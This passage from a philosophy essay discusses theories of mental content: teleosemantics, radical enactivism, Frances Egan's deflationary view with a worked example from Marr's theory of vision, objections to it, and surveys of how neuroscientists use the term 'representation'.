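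Unlike a heartbeat, a honeybee's dance corresponds to a place according to a rule. If a dance sends other bees 40 degrees too far to the left, we can explain what went wrong by comparing that place with where the nectar is. We can't explain a failed heartbeat this way. Someone could still refuse to call the dance false, but would then have to explain what accuracy requires besides such a rule and a function of following it. Miłkowski's view that theorists solved the hard problem decades ago is too optimistic, given the disputes over exactly what a frog's signal represents. But those disputes are about which content the signal has, not whether anything can separate accuracy from covariation.

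Planning is harder to explain without content than catching a ball. A fielder can keep looking at the ball, but someone at the office planning a new route home can't see the streets she is choosing between. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call such tasks "representation-hungry". Hutto and Myin could say that people plan with the help of language, but rats also seem to plan routes.

*Radicalizing Enactivism* also has to explain how content arises once there is language. According to a review, the book stops short of rejecting content altogether, which it calls "really radical enactivism" and considers a step too far. If shared practices can give words truth conditions, then natural facts about those practices must be enough for content. We would then need a reason to think that natural facts about a bee's dance can never be enough for content.

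### Egan's mathematical contents

Frances Egan developed her deflationary account in a 2025 book, and Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises it in three claims:

- Calling a brain state a representation doesn't imply that it stands in any special relation to what it represents.
- A state's content isn't essential to it, so the same kind of state could have had a different content or none.
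- We always attribute content for some practical purpose.

Egan is a realist about vehicles. She thinks the brain really contains the structures that scientists call representations, and really performs computations. But she denies that a theory of these structures and computations must also explain how they come to be about anything.

Her main example is Marr's theory of vision. In one step of the theory, the visual system finds places where the light reaching the eye changes sharply. Suppose a row of points is dim on the left and bright on the right. The system first blurs the row to reduce the effect of random flickers. We can do this here by giving each point the value (left + 2 × middle + right) ÷ 4. The system then measures how the slope of the blurred row changes, which we can calculate at each point as left − 2 × middle + right.

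| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Change in slope | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

We assume the light stays at 10 to the left of A and 50 to the right of F. The bottom row changes from positive to negative between C and D, where the light jumps.

According to Egan, cells compute this function if we can match their states with the numbers so that whenever the input cells are in the states matched with the top row, the output cells go into the states matched with the bottom row. She calls these numbers the mathematical content of the states. They describe how the cells affect one another, and they would be the same if the cells were responding to sound instead of light.

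To explain how an animal sees objects, we also need some facts about its surroundings. Light often changes sharply at the edge of an object, so an animal that responds to these changes will usually respond to edges. Egan thinks this explains the animal's success without appealing to content. We can add that the cells represent edges, but she calls this a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain.

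The gloss also lets us say when the animal makes a mistake. Suppose the edge of a shadow produces the same row of numbers. The cells are wrong if we say they represent edges of objects but right if we say they represent sharp changes in light, even though the computation is the same in both cases.

Egan treats the frog the same way. If we are interested in the frog's place in its environment, we may say that its signal represents flies. If we want to know how the signal helps the frog survive, "food" is a better description, and if we are studying how the mechanism works, "small dark moving thing" is better. On Egan's view, there is no further fact about which description gives the real content.

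Egan compares attributing beliefs with measuring temperature. When we say a room is 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical state, but physicists don't have to explain any relation between the room and the number 20. Similarly, when we say someone believes that it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a state that helps cause that person's behaviour. Egan applies this to Oscar and Twin Oscar. "Water" and "twin-water" can pick out the same inner state in both men, just as 100°C and 212°F pick out the same temperature.

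The *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers name one temperature, whereas the two words name different liquids. But Egan uses the words to pick out what is going on inside the two men, not the liquids around them. The objection succeeds only if the men's mental states include their relations to those liquids, as Burge thinks they do.

### Why does the gloss work?

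Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, doubts that mathematical content is really content, since it amounts only to a match between brain states and numbers. Orlandi also argues that our inability to specify exactly what a toad's cells represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Some descriptions, such as that the cells represent the phases of the moon, are clearly wrong whatever we want to explain.

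Orlandi also objects to Egan's claim that a state could have had a different content. Cells in the visual and auditory systems might compute the same function and still be in different kinds of state, because what a state represents may be part of what makes it the kind of state it is. Orlandi compares the cells with an aneroid barometer, which can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures. This shows that Egan can't just assume that content is inessential. But the comparison partly supports Egan, since a barometer measures altitude only because people use it to do so.

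The most important objection is that Egan doesn't explain why her glosses work. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out a state that leads her to take an umbrella, not one that makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can explain this by saying that the state really does represent rain.

Egan already has an answer for vision: sharp changes in light usually come from the edges of objects. A realist such as Shea can accept this and reply that content consists in exactly this kind of correlation, one that explains an animal's success. Egan and Shea agree about much of what happens in the brain and the environment, but they disagree about whether those facts give a state its content or only make one description of it more useful than another. Beliefs are harder for Egan, because no simple correlation connects them with what they are about. People form beliefs about rain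 from forecasts, wet coats and the sound of a gutter, and Egan would have to explain what makes a single description fit all these cases.

### Are vehicles easier to identify than contents?

Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles while leaving content out of the theory. Suppose a researcher records a cell while showing an animal two pictures. The cell fires five times in response to each picture, but early for one and late for the other. The two responses are the same if the vehicle is the number of times the cell fires, but different if it is the timing. The researcher might choose the timing because it distinguishes the pictures, and might later decide that the real vehicle is a pattern across hundreds of cells. At each stage, she uses an assumption about what the activity represents to decide which activity to count as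 a representation.

In a reply to a similar question, Egan accepts that researchers start with an animal's ability, such as seeing where an object is, and describe it in terms of content. They then test which features of the surroundings vary with the animal's inner states. She denies that they must mention content in the resulting explanation. This distinction between using content in research and using it in the explanation is sound as far as it goes. Chemists used the notion of phlogiston in experiments that helped them understand burning, but their eventual explanation didn't include it.

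Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might describe everything in causal terms, but they think this would leave out how central content is to scientific practice. Their objection is stronger if a complete causal description of the brain would not settle which activity is the vehicle. Egan would then have to accept either that vehicles also depend on our purposes or that content helps determine what the vehicles are. Mace and Roskies suspect that her view will turn out to be one of these positions.

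### What neuroscientists mean by "representation"

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers to find out how they use the word "representation". Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, such as pictures of faces, then rated on a seven-point scale whether they would describe the brain activity as representing the picture, being about it, identifying it, carrying information about it, processing it or responding to it.

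A very large majority agreed that cognition involves representations. Yet on average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity in the examples represented the pictures. They were more willing to say that it responded to the pictures or processed them. Their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two confident groups.

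Favela and Machery varied several details that a theory of content might treat as important. It made little difference whether the response came from one neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the survey didn't establish this for neuroscientists. Describing the area as part of a larger network for recognising faces had no clear effect on whether people said it represented faces. When an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, both neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree with the statement that it had misrepresented the house.

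Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise, and that researchers may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. In a commentary with the same title, Richmond (2023) argues that their study doesn't suit its purpose and relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. It seems possible for a scientist to use a concept well without being able to apply it to a brief description of an unfamiliar experiment. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, observes that the lack of an agreed definition hasn't hindered research.

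In the discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Favela says he would rather get rid of the term. Machery has become more interested in why an imprecise term is so useful. Favela compares "representation" with "gene", whose looseness may help biologists in different fields talk to one another.

Some research needs only a simple rule for determining what a neural state represents. *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* (2026) identifies the represented colour by which colour stimulus produces the state, and the represented location by where in the visual field the stimulus has to appear. As a general theory of content, this rule would run into the disjunction problem. That matters less in the laboratory, because researchers choose what to show people and can compare the resulting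 brain activity with what those people experience.

To explain errors, researchers need a standard of correctness that recordings of the brain don't provide by themselves. People often see a face in an electrical socket, and Baker and colleagues imagine that the socket produces the same activity in a face-responsive brain area as a real face does. This response is a mistake only if the area has a task, such as recognising other people. Shea would look for a task that the area has the function of performing, while Egan would let researchers choose a description that suits what they want to explain.

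The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects that much of this research isn't about mental representation. In the discussion with Favela and Machery, he says that anyone who spent a week on a neurology ward would stop doubting that mental representations exist, because injury and disease can selectively destroy the abilities that depend on them. Eliminativists would describe the patients' losses differently. But even a complete account of how cells respond to a face on a screen wouldn't explain how someone can think about her absent sister, or what she has lost when she no longer can.
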